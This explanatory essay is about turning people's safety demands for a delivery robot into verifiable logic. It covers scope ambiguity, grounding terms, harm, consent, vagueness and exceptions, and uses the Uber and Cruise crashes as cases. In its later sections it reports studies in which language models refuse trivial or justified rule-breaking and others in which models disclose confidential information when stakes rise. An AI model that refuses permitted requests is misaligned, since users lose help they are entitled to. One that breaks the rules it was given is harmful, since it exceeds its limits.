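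"Not" makes probability harder still. "The robot is not 99 per cent certain to stop" normally means that the chance of stopping is below 99 per cent, but a hasty translator could move the "not" and get a 99 per cent chance of not stopping:

> ¬P≥0.99 (F Stops)
>
> P≥0.99 (¬F Stops)

If the robot stops 98 times in a hundred, the upper formula is true and the lower one is false by a wide margin. Many language models struggle with this kind of wording. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models, and only nine beat the random baseline on its measure of minimum competence. Twenty-five of the 29 did better with a negative prefix, as in "improbable", than with a separate "not", and the four exceptions were all small models.

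### How readings multiply

A quantifier is a word such as "every", "a" or "most" that indicates how many things a statement covers. Two quantifiers can come in two orders, three in six, four in 24 and five in 120. Fortunately, many of these orderings mean the same thing. "Every robot must report every fault to an operator" has three quantifiers and six orderings, but only four meanings:

| Ordering | Who gets the reports |
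|---|---|
| ∃o ∀r ∀f or ∃o ∀f ∀r | One operator gets every report |
| ∀r ∃o ∀f | Each robot has an operator who gets all its reports |
| ∀f ∃o ∀r | Each fault has an operator who hears about it from every robot |
| ∀r ∀f ∃o or ∀f ∀r ∃o | Any operator will do, each time |

Two neighbouring "every"s can swap places without changing the meaning, and so can two neighbouring "a"s. The 24 orderings of two "every"s and two "a"s therefore give 14 different meanings.

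Other orderings do not produce valid formulas. Hobbs and Shieber, who published an algorithm in 1987 for listing the valid ones, used the sentence "Every representative of a company saw most samples." Its three quantified phrases can be ordered six ways, but only five give a reading. The invalid ordering puts "every representative" first, "most samples" second and "a company" last. Its formula would start with "for every representative of c" but introduce the company c only later, so the first c would be undefined.

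Long sentences can still have a very large number of possible readings. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2008 count by Koller and colleagues. In the Rondane Treebank, a collection of analysed sentences, 5 per cent of the sentences had at least 650,000 possible analyses when every scope ordering was counted. Koller and colleagues devised a way to remove equivalent readings from such lists and find the best one.

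Even without duplicates, a list of grammatical readings can contain some that nobody intends. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) use a grammar of English to generate readings and a solver to compare the resulting formulas. Two formulas are equivalent if the solver can find no situation in which they differ. Their program accepted "No A is P" as a translation of "Some A is not P" because the grammar allows "not" to take scope over "some". "Some exits are not blocked" could then mean that every exit is clear, though Clark and Katz concede that speakers would not ordinarily mean this.

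Experts can also list too few readings. The answer key for the rover sentence contains the separate and the joint guarantee. In an appendix, however, Aruta and colleagues derive two more readings from "a hazardous area". In one, each rover can avoid some hazardous area, perhaps a different one for each. In the other, there is one hazardous area that all the rovers can avoid. Either reading would let a rover drive through every hazardous area except one. The key therefore has two of at least four readings, although only a strange speaker would mean the other two.

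### Which readings people and models prefer

People usually interpret quantifiers in the order they hear them. Linguists call the result the surface reading and its opposite the inverse reading. Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, compared language models with people in English and Chinese. They wrote 60 sentences per language, half like "Every child climbed a tree" and half like "A child climbed every tree". Each sentence came with two stories, one for each reading. For seven models, all small or old by now, they calculated how unexpected the sentence was after each story. They took the reading whose story made the sentence less unexpected as the model's preference. The human data came from an earlier study by Fang, in which native speakers and learners rated from one to seven how well such sentences fitted the stories.

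People preferred the surface reading for both "every … a" and "a … every" sentences, though they accepted the inverse reading more readily in English than in Chinese. Most of the models also preferred the surface reading for "every … a", but they mostly favoured the inverse reading for "a … every". When asked directly for a probability, the newer DeepSeek-R1 favoured the surface reading in 96.7 per cent of the Chinese cases and just over 73 per cent of the English ones.

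Fang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in half of this design. If all the children climb the same tree, then every child has climbed a tree, so "Every child climbed a tree" is true in both stories. Accepting it in the one-tree story doesn't show that anyone had the inverse reading in mind. Only the "a … every" sentences separate the two readings, and the models and the people disagreed on those.

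If the human preference carries over to safety demands, most residents who say "every robot has an operator who can stop it" mean one operator each. Residents who want one person in charge of the fleet would be clearer if they named that person first: "There must be an operator who can stop every robot." Word order is a weaker guide in sentences with "not". Liu and colleagues showed nine people the sentence "The novel has not been banned in many schools" and asked how it related to the claim that many schools had banned the book. Five saw a contradiction, and four thought both could be true. When the researchers spelled out either reading, all nine agreed.

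Newer models translate better overall, but scope remains their weak point. For Aruta and colleagues, two experts wrote 1,100 English sentences with their formulas, which made up most of the study's raw material. On the test sentences with a single reading, the leading systems were right 85 to 88 per cent of the time. On the 31 sentences with two readings, GPT-5.4 got 68 per cent right, the best small model trained for the task 63 per cent, and another small model only 27 per cent. The usual mistake was to merge the two readings into one formula or to give only one of them. With so few sentences, each score could be off by about 17 points, and stronger models have appeared since. But the prompt included an explicit instruction to write out every reading, which an engineer in a hurry may leave out.

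Checking a formula with a second model is not much of a safeguard, because both models may make the same default guess about what the residents meant. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gives an example from a different problem with "not", in sets of rules that refer to each other in a circle. When its prompts left the meaning of "not" open, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed exactly the same pattern of answers, yet the best-fitting formal definitions matched only 90 of the 120 answers.

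## Tying "person", "harm" and "consent" to variables

Settling what each "not" and "every" applies to still leaves a formula full of names, such as Person, Harmed and Moving. To a verifier these are empty labels until somebody ties them to variables in the world model. This work is called grounding, and every word in the demand needs it. For "The robot must go slowly near children", an engineer might fill in a table like this:

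| Word | Variables in the world model | Rule | What supplies the values on the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| slowly | the robot's speed | true if the speed is at most 1 m/s | wheel sensors |
| near | positions of the robot and of person p | true if they are at most 5 m apart | laser scanner |
| child | height of person p | true if p is under 1.4 m tall | an estimate from camera images |

Height stands in for age because this world model has no variable for age. Even if a proof based on the table is correct, the robot could still drive past a tall ten-year-old at full speed. The engineer could drop the word "child" and have the robot slow down near everybody, but this would make every trip slower. She could add ages to the world model, but camera software would then have to guess them. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a neural network to replace the handwritten rule, so that Child(p) is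 true whenever the network labels p a child. The proof then depends on the labels being correct. The variables also need clear written descriptions, because Amazon has found that the accuracy of automatic translation depends on them.

Sometimes no variable matches a word, even approximately. If the residents say that the robot must not frighten anyone, the engineer will find no variable for fear and will probably use speed and distance instead. A robot that silently approaches a blind man from behind and stops two metres away may satisfy the resulting formula and still frighten him.

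### People away from the crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no pedestrian crossing at that spot. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had processed the sensor data.

The software classified every object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For instance, it normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave objects in the class "other" no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were.

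| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
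| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, none of which seemed to be crossing it. When the software finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm. The car hit her at 39 mph. It had been 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the crash, and by a rough calculation it could have stopped within about 42 metres, even under the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake.

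The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and even if it had, she might still have died. NBC Boston quoted an NTSB document saying that the software could not recognise a pedestrian "unless that object was near a crosswalk". The final report says instead that the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, but might still predict that they would cross if it had continuously classified them as pedestrians. The report still concludes that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

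Grounding was only one cause of the collision. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on her phone. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software controlled the car. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

Uber's car had no formal specification of this kind, but suppose that an engineer had written one using the software's own labels:

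> G ∀x ((LabelledPedestrian(x) ∧ InPath(x)) → Braking)

The crash satisfies this formula because the software never applied the label "pedestrian", so the if-part was never true. The formula should refer to people, whatever the software labels them, and the world model should include the ways the software can mislabel them. The fatal trace then violates the formula, and the proof correctly fails. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can state what safety means for a whole vehicle even when they cannot define correct object detection.

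An engineer could also define "person" broadly, as anything of roughly human size that might move. The delivery robot would then brake for wheelie bins and for a coat on a washing line, so a town that wants this definition should expect slower deliveries. Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent this sort of unnecessary braking.

### Harm compared with what?

A camera can detect a person, but no sensor can detect harm, because harm is a comparison between how somebody fares and some baseline. Suppose a woman with a chest infection has a health score of 60 out of 100 on Monday. The delivery robot brings her antibiotics a day late, and by Friday her score is 50. That is lower than her score on Monday and the 70 she would have had with prompt delivery, but higher than the 40 she would have had without antibiotics.

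| Harm means being worse off than | Baseline | Did the robot harm her? |
|---|---|---|
| before | 60 | Yes, by 10 points |
| if the robot had done nothing | 40 | No, she is 10 points better off |
| under a chosen default, here prompt delivery | 70 | Yes, by 20 points |

Comparing her condition with Monday's needs only two measurements, but it counts the infection as harm done by the robot. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that an account based on losses alone cannot distinguish deaths caused by doctors from deaths caused by diseases. This comparison can also make a rule impossible to obey. If prompt delivery could have kept her no higher than 55, the robot would count as harming her whatever it did.

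The other two baselines need a world model that can compute what would have happened otherwise. Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA, like Dalrymple's original, uses doing nothing as the baseline in its example specification. By that standard, neither the late delivery nor a failure to deliver counts as harm.

"Doing nothing" needs grounding as well. In the cycle-lane crash, it could mean that the robot stays in its depot, in which case the cyclist rides home unhurt. It could also mean that the robot sends no new commands and rolls on across the lane. Whether braking harmed the cyclist then depends on whether the robot would have cleared the lane in time.

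Richens and colleagues let the modeller choose a default action, which may or may not be doing nothing. Their measure of harm, slightly simplified, is

> harm = Σ P(o* | what happened) × max(0, U(o*) − U(o))

Here o is the actual outcome, o* ranges over the outcomes the default action might have had, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The "max" replaces negative differences with zero, so being better off in some comparisons does not cancel being worse off in others.

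Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80 per cent survive in total. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The survival rates are identical, but with no treatment as the default, the first treatment has an expected harm of 0 and the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived untreated. Harm can't be calculated from survival rates alone, so the world model has to represent why each patient dies.

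Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

An action harms a person when the person ends up below the default level d and choosing that action instead of some available alternative causes a worse outcome instead of a better one.

With a default of 70, the late delivery harmed the woman because the robot could have come on time. If a flood had closed the only bridge until Tuesday, the robot's only other option would have been not to deliver at all. She would still have been below the default, but the robot would not have harmed her.

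The default separates harming people from failing to benefit them. A man who considers giving his friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them has not harmed the friend, who had no reason to expect them. A waiter who gets no tip also goes without something he could have been given. Beckers and colleagues think it makes sense to call him harmed in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. They consider this flexibility an advantage.

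The condition about causes deals with a different problem, injuries that would have happened anyway. Suppose the robot knocks a woman down one second before a van would have hit her and injured her just as badly. Because she would have been in hospital either way, a plain comparison with doing nothing shows no harm, and Dalrymple's sample specification would not count her. Beckers and colleagues have a similar case, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. Their definition of causation allows them to hold some actual facts fixed, such as the fact that the van did not hit the woman. If that stays fixed and the robot's push is removed, she is unhurt, so the push caused her injury.

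Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by leaving out the path through which one event prevented the other, but they don't think this path should always be left out. In one of their cases, a thief steals a dollar from a man, which stops another thief from taking two. In another, a woman shoots a captive dead to spare him from being tortured to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, but people tend to call the theft harmful and are less willing to call the shot harmful, so Richens and colleagues calculate harm differently in each. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives the modeller too much freedom to get the desired answer.

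Verdicts also depend on which actions the world model contains. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its makers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have scored 0, hitting the fence scores 0.5, and no injury scores 1, which is also the default. If the model contains only steering into the fence and carrying on, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because carrying on would have been worse. Bob says he could have swerved around the stationary car if he had been alerted. If the model also includes alerting him, and assumes he is right, the crash counts as strict harm.

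Both definitions have counterexamples, and the usual reply is to choose another default. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine, to which the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor by definition harmed nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that the natural default in such a case is no treatment, and compared with that, the medicine did harm the patient. They object to thresholds with the example of a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief and is still rich. If the default is an ordinary standard of living, the theft does no harm, so the default has to change with the person's wealth.

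Neither paper gives a general method for choosing defaults. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, call the definition with a default level an appealing starting point but admit that implementing it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge". The residents can at least say what they expect from the robot, and they might well regard prompt delivery as the default for antibiotics but not for pizza.

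### Consent and lies

Suppose the robot carries parcels into people's hallways, and the residents demand that it never film inside a home without the owner's consent. The obvious variable is whether the owner tapped "Agree" in the company's app. But she may have tapped it only because the company told her it deletes the footage every evening, when it actually keeps the footage for years.

According to the standard view in philosophy and much of the law, people consent only if they agree knowingly, competently and freely, so someone deceived into agreeing has not consented. Most lay people seem to disagree. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) gave American adults short stories in which somebody agrees to something because of a deliberate lie about a condition they had set for agreeing. Participants rated how far the person had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

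| The lie | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Police officers looking for illegal guns say that they only want to look for drugs | 82 |
| A married man tells a woman who refuses to sleep with married men that he is single | 77 |
| A house seller denies that there are termites | 73 |
| A researcher lies about the purpose of a study | 73 |
| A surgeon says that insurance will pay for an operation | 67 |
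| A man denies having HIV and infects his partner | 49 |

Only 12 per cent of participants rated the married man's case below the midpoint of the scale, and 66 per cent rated the surgery case above it. Participants still thought the liars had done wrong, and on average rated the married man's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness. They largely agreed with the standard view that threats and incapacity invalidate consent. Each story had only about 50 to 100 participants, and opinions on the surgeon varied widely, but the pattern held across more than two dozen scenarios.

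Some lies do defeat consent in lay people's eyes. Sommers found that their judgements resemble an old legal distinction between lies about the nature of an act and lies about side issues. The two views can be written like this:

> Standard: Agreed ∧ Competent ∧ ¬Forced ∧ ¬Deceived
>
> Lay: Agreed ∧ Competent ∧ ¬Forced ∧ ¬DeceivedAboutNature

Of these variables, the app records only Agreed. To ground Deceived, the world model must contain what the company told the owner, what was true, and whether she would have refused had she known, which is another counterfactual. DeceivedAboutNature also requires distinguishing the act itself from its side issues. *Commonsense Consent* does not settle whether keeping the footage for years changes the nature of filming. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) warns that a measure of what is essential to an act must not rely on ideas about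 consent, or the explanation becomes circular.

Anyone who consents in the standard sense also consents in the lay sense, so the standard formula is the cautious choice for an engineer when consent gives the robot permission, as in filming. It is the less cautious choice when consent creates a duty. For example, a robot might have to call an ambulance for any injured person who consents. If a man agrees because a bystander has falsely told him that the ambulance is free, he has not consented on the standard view, so the robot need not call one.

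Using the lay formula for filming has its own danger, because residents who think a deceived person can consent may still be furious about the deception, as Sommers's participants were. If the town wants to forbid lying to people about the cameras, it should ask for that in a separate rule.

### How close is too close?

"The robot must not come too close to anyone" seems easier to tie to a variable because the robot already measures distances, but "too close" is still vague. Suppose some residents would set the limit at 1.0 metre and others at 1.5 metres. A robot that passes a pedestrian at 1.2 metres obeys the first limit and breaks the second.

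The difference matters on narrow pavements. If the robot is 0.6 metres wide and a pedestrian 0.5, a pavement of 2.4 metres leaves a gap of at most 1.3 metres between them. The robot can get past if the cut-off is 1.0 metre, but has to wait or find another street if it is 1.5.

One response is to avoid choosing a cut-off. In the approach that philosophers call supervaluation, a vague sentence is true if it is true under every admissible cut-off, meaning every one that a competent speaker could reasonably adopt. It is false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise it is neither. If the admissible cut-offs run from 1.0 to 1.5 metres, "the robot is too close" is true at 0.8 metres, false at 2 metres and neither at 1.2. A safety rule then has to hold under all of them:

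> For every c from 1.0 to 1.5: G ∀p (Distance(p) ≥ c)

As with the contact and escape formulas, proving the strictest version is enough, which here is the one for 1.5 metres.

Other rules have no strictest cut-off. Suppose the robot must beep whenever it is too close to someone and stay silent otherwise. At 1.2 metres, the cut-off of 1.5 metres requires a beep and the cut-off of 1.0 metres requires silence. The robot can satisfy both only by never being between 1.0 and 1.5 metres from anyone, which is impossible if a pedestrian walks up to it. The engineer then has to pick a cut-off or change the rule, perhaps by letting the robot either beep or stay silent within that range.

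The main alternative is graded truth, in which a sentence can be partly true. "Too close" might be fully true up to 1.0 metre, fully false from 1.5 metres, and in between true to the degree

> (1.5 − distance) / 0.5

At 1.2 metres this gives 0.6, which is a score for how well the word fits, not a 60 per cent chance of a collision or the share of residents who would object. With these scores, a route planner can tell a pass at 1.05 metres from one at 1.45, whereas supervaluation puts both in the same undecided band.

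For a proof, however, somebody still has to set the highest acceptable degree of truth. If the limit is 0.2, the robot must stay at least 1.4 metres away, so the engineer has still chosen a cut-off. Adding up the scores is also risky. Passing ten people at 1.45 metres and passing one person at 1.0 metre both total 1.0, so a planner that minimises the total would treat the two routes as equally good. Graded truth also gives odd results in logic. Under the most common rules, "either the robot is too close or it isn't" is only 0.6 true at 1.2 metres, whereas supervaluation makes it simply true because it holds whichever cut-off one picks.

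Neither method accounts for measurement error. If the scanner can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the robot must keep a measured distance of 1.6 metres to guarantee an actual distance of 1.5 metres. A better scanner would shrink that margin, but it would not help anyone decide between requiring 1.0 metres and 1.5 metres.

The ends of the range are vague too. An engineer can widen the range to be safe, but every extra ten centimetres keeps the robot off more pavements, and only the residents know whether they would accept that.

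## Exceptions that people leave unsaid

Suppose a resident says that the robot must never cross the solid line in the middle of the road. The engineer settles the scope of every word, ties each one to a variable, and writes:

> G ¬CrossesLine

One morning a cyclist falls two metres in front of the robot. The robot cannot stop in time, there is a wall on one side, and the road across the line is empty. The sensible thing is to swerve around her, but the formula forbids that, so a robot that provably satisfies it will run into her. If asked about this case, the resident would have said that of course the robot should swerve. He didn't mention it because a human driver would have known to do so without being told.

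If the town also has a rule against hitting people, no robot can satisfy both rules on this trace, and an attempt to prove that a robot obeys both will fail. The failure exposes the missing exception, but it happens only if the world model includes cyclists who fall, since otherwise both proofs succeed.

The resident's rule is defeasible, meaning it holds by default but gives way to exceptions. Logicians and engineers have several ways to write such rules, all of which can let the robot swerve but can also go wrong.

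### Adding an "unless" clause

The most direct repair is to write the exception into the formula:

> G (CrossesLine → PersonInLane)

The robot may now cross the line only while there is a person in its lane. This permits the swerve, but it also permits the robot to swerve into the path of a van, so the engineer adds a condition:

> G (CrossesLine → (PersonInLane ∧ ¬Oncoming))

Then other residents bring up a dog, a fallen branch, and a police officer who waves the robot across. Some of these exceptions have their own exceptions. The robot may go around a branch, for instance, but perhaps not if children are playing on the other side of the road.

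Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, used language models to generate circumstances that make everyday actions more or less acceptable. Setting a fire is fine at a barbecue, for example, but dangerous in a field of dry grass. They collected 578,000 circumstances for 115,000 actions, or about five each, and human raters judged 85.9 per cent of a sample valid. That average depends on how many circumstances the program generated and kept, so it doesn't show how many exceptions an action really has. Circumstances also combine, as when somebody is camping in that field of dry grass. If only ten of them matter to the line rule, and each can be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

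A broad exception, such as "unless it is necessary", would remove the need for a list, but somebody would still have to ground "necessary". If it includes avoiding a delay, the robot may cross the line whenever it gets stuck behind a slow cyclist. Even PersonInLane can be too broad. If "lane" means the whole length of the street, a busy street always has somebody in it, so the rule forbids nothing when no van is coming. The engineer can check, as with the rule about the pavement, the ramp and the bus stop, whether any possible trace violates the formula. This check catches an exception that cancels the rule entirely, but not one that leaves it in force only when the street is empty, such as at four in the morning.

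### Default logic

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, lets a reasoner draw a conclusion as long as nothing it knows stands in the way. *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* gives the parts of a default rule as a prerequisite, one or more justifications, and a consequent. The line rule could look like this:

> Line : Keep / Keep

Line, the prerequisite, means that there is a solid line beside the robot. Keep means that the robot must keep to its lane, and it serves as both justification and consequent. In words: if there is a solid line, and nothing known contradicts the robot's having to keep to its lane, conclude that it has to. A second default covers the accident:

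> Fallen : ¬Keep / ¬Keep

If someone has fallen in front of the robot, we can assume it is free to leave the lane unless something we know contradicts that.

On an ordinary day only the first default applies, and the robot keeps to its lane. When the cyclist falls, both prerequisites are true and the defaults conflict. Whichever default the robot applies first blocks the other, so it concludes Keep if it starts with the first and ¬Keep if it starts with the second. Default logic allows both results as consistent sets of conclusions, called extensions, and has no rule for choosing between them. The textbook example is a penguin, which flies according to the default for birds but not according to the default for penguins.

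One way out is to give the second default priority. Rintanen, in *Lexicographic priorities in default logic*, does this in general by ordering the defaults and preferring the extensions that come out best under that order. Another is to change the first default so that the fall blocks it:

> Line : Keep ∧ ¬Fallen / Keep

This works, but every further exception has to go into the justification, so the long list is back.

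A default depends on what the robot knows, whereas the "unless" formula depends on whether someone has actually fallen. In default logic, a new fact can overturn a conclusion that followed from earlier facts, which cannot happen in ordinary logic. A robot that has not seen the cyclist will conclude that it must keep to its lane, and it will withdraw that conclusion once it sees her. This makes defaults practical on a street where nobody can check every possible exception first, but it also leaves the default in force when the robot misses or misreads a sensor signal.

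### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right but still hit the pedestrian. After stopping, it tried to move out of traffic, pulling the pedestrian forward. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, the car came to rest on top of the pedestrian, and first responders then freed the person.

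In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise told the American road-safety regulator that its cars pulled over after many collisions but stayed where they were after others, depending on such things as who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the car pulled over with a person underneath because the software wrongly classified the crash as a collision from the side. The problem was therefore not simply that nobody had thought of an exception for a person under the car.

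So the software did have exceptions, but they depended on how it classified the collision. As a default, a better rule might be:

> Collision : ¬PersonUnderneath / PullOver

This version mentions the danger directly, but it might not have helped. If the car hasn't detected that someone is underneath, nothing contradicts the justification for pulling over, so it pulls over. A more cautious rule would keep the car where it is unless it has positive evidence that the road under and around it is clear. But cars would then block traffic after minor scrapes, perhaps with an ambulance waiting behind them.

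Testing would probably not have revealed the problem in time. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a million miles of test driving would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of producing one. After the crash, Cruise developed a software update and reported that, with it, the car would have remained stationary.

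### Ranked rules

An engineer can also keep rules free of exceptions by ranking them, so that a lower rule gives way to a higher one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) develops this approach for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a number that measures how badly the outcome violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority, which need not rank every pair.

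One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less. Suppose the robot has three options when the cyclist falls, and the rule against hurting people ranks above the line rule:

| Option | Energy of the impact on a person | Time across the line |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 100 joules | 0 seconds |
| Swerve just around her | 0 joules | 2 seconds |
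| Swerve widely around her | 0 joules | 5 seconds |

Braking in the lane ranks below both swerves on the higher rule, so the robot rejects it even though it never crosses the line. The two swerves are equal on the higher rule, so the robot picks the one that spends less time across the line and swerves just around her. Nobody had to list fallen cyclists as an exception. The same ranking covers the dog if the higher rule protects animals. The robot always has at least one best option, even when every option breaks some rule. A verifier would now prove that the robot never picks an outcome when a better one is available, rather than that it never crosses the line.

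The difficulty is then in ranking the rules. A car that swerves just around the cyclist might pass 20 centimetres from her head, so the town may want a further rule about clearance. Censi and colleagues describe a car that can either squeeze past an obstacle within its lane or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. The car stays in its lane if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and crosses if clearance ranks higher. If neither ranks above the other, the developers choose. A town's cyclists and drivers might well rank the two rules differently. Ideally, Censi and colleagues say, the priorities would be set by nationwide regulations based on public discourse.

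A ranking of safety rules can seem reasonable but give a bad result in a particular case. Censi and colleagues also describe a car that must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle across the line. If avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ranks above avoiding other collisions, the car hits the object. Suppose the object is the fallen cyclist, the robot would not be at fault for hitting her, and the alternative is to scrape a van's wing mirror, which would be its fault. Under that ranking the robot hits the cyclist, because even a minor violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. An engineer can avoid this by giving the two rules equal rank and adding their weighted violations, but then someone has to decide how much damage to vans is as bad as a broken leg.

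A ranking can also make a rule nearly worthless without any visible exception. If punctuality ranks above the rule against crossing the line, the robot will cross whenever doing so saves it a second.

### When people think a rule may be broken

Whichever notation an engineer uses, she needs to know which exceptions people accept. Awad, Levine and colleagues studied this using the familiar rule against jumping a queue in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022). They recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about queues at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, in 25 scenarios altogether, and said whether a particular person could go to the front. In one scenario, a customer had dropped his soup spoon and needed another.

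Participants rarely agreed unanimously on whether the person could jump the queue. The share who would allow it varied gradually across scenarios, and a simple exception such as "unless you aren't asking for the main service" did not explain the pattern. Participants also rated how much better or worse off various people would be, and their verdicts correlated most closely with their ratings of what would happen if everyone in that situation jumped the queue. This is only a correlation, but the question is especially suited to robots, because every robot in a fleet that runs the same software really will do the same thing.

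Awad and colleagues also found that rating the consequences first did not change people's verdicts in any of the 25 scenarios. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to ask residents detailed questions about a rule without swaying their answers.

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on 148 cases involving three rules, one of them about waiting in a queue. Of 86 people, 88 per cent would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar order without waiting, but only 5 per cent would let a passenger with three hours until her flight skip the queue. Another rule, invented for the study, banned jumping into a summer camp's pool with a big splash. Some versions said the rule was there to keep water off children's paintings, and others said it was there to spare the children the noise. In the paintings version, only 32 per cent of 60 people would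 make an exception for a girl who jumped quietly but still made a big splash. In the noise version, 70 per cent would let a child jump in to escape a bee.

The models of the time did badly. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, scored 54 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 49 for random guessing. In almost all its mistakes, it stuck to the rule when most people would have made an exception. A prompt that led it through the rule's purpose and the gains and losses of breaking it raised the score to 64. It did worst on the question about purpose, answering no better than chance.

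More recent experiments give mixed results. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 Americans ten scenarios, each with a policy and a violation that could be more or less serious. When a friend had set a limit of $10 for flour, 92 per cent would pay $10.01. To help someone who had fainted on the pavement ahead, 83 per cent would drive through a red light. Most would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 91 per cent refused one 15 miles outside it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, refused nearly all the violations, often including the extra cent for flour.

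GPT-4o's refusal rates initially differed from people's by an average of 43 percentage points. Training on people's yes-or-no answers reduced this gap to 29 points, and training on 50 of their written explanations per scenario reduced it to 16. DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that explanations were critical, but in their own results Gemini 2.5 Flash improved more with yes-or-no answers, which reduced its gap from 37 points to 16, than with explanations, which reduced it to 22. The stronger finding is that training on one scenario also helped with the others, which suggests that the models learned something more general than a price limit for flour.

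Newer models do much better when the exceptions are written down. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, tested 12 models on 107 scenarios built from professional rules in medicine, law, finance and national security, including exceptions such as when a doctor may break confidentiality. The models recommended an action that fitted the rules 95.9 per cent of the time. When a scenario involved an exception, they more often missed one that applied than invoked one that didn't, though both errors were rare. Language models graded the responses, and no professional checked the scenarios.

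A second experiment in *ContextAdapt* is more worrying for safety rules. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi raised the stakes in medical cases, but not enough for the rules to let a doctor disclose confidential information. Ten of the 12 models became more likely to get the answer wrong. Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5 per cent correct to 30 per cent because it disclosed the information anyway. Such a model might well let the robot cross the line for a parcel marked "urgent" as well as for the fallen cyclist.

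In a different setting, models are still strict. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the time. They engaged with the reason for breaking the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases, but this did not stop them refusing. These results do not contradict *ContextAdapt*, because helping a user evade a rule is different from applying one. Still, a model's willingness to make exceptions seems to depend so much on the task and the stakes that an engineer shouldn't let the model fill in the residents' exceptions for them.

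### Questions that could change the verdict

The alternative is to ask, and a program can help find questions worth asking. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained one to ask about everyday moral situations. Their program builds on Delphi, an earlier model that reads a short description of an action and gives probabilities that it is bad, OK or good. Offering someone a cup of coffee is normally good, but "Who did you offer it to?" is a useful question because the answer could be a colleague or a toddler. "When did you offer it?" is less useful because hardly any answer would change the verdict.

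During training, the program generates a question, and a second model imagines two answers, one that makes the action look better and one that makes it look worse. The program adds each answer to the description and has Delphi judge both versions. The further apart the two judgements are, the bigger the reward. The measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

> JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

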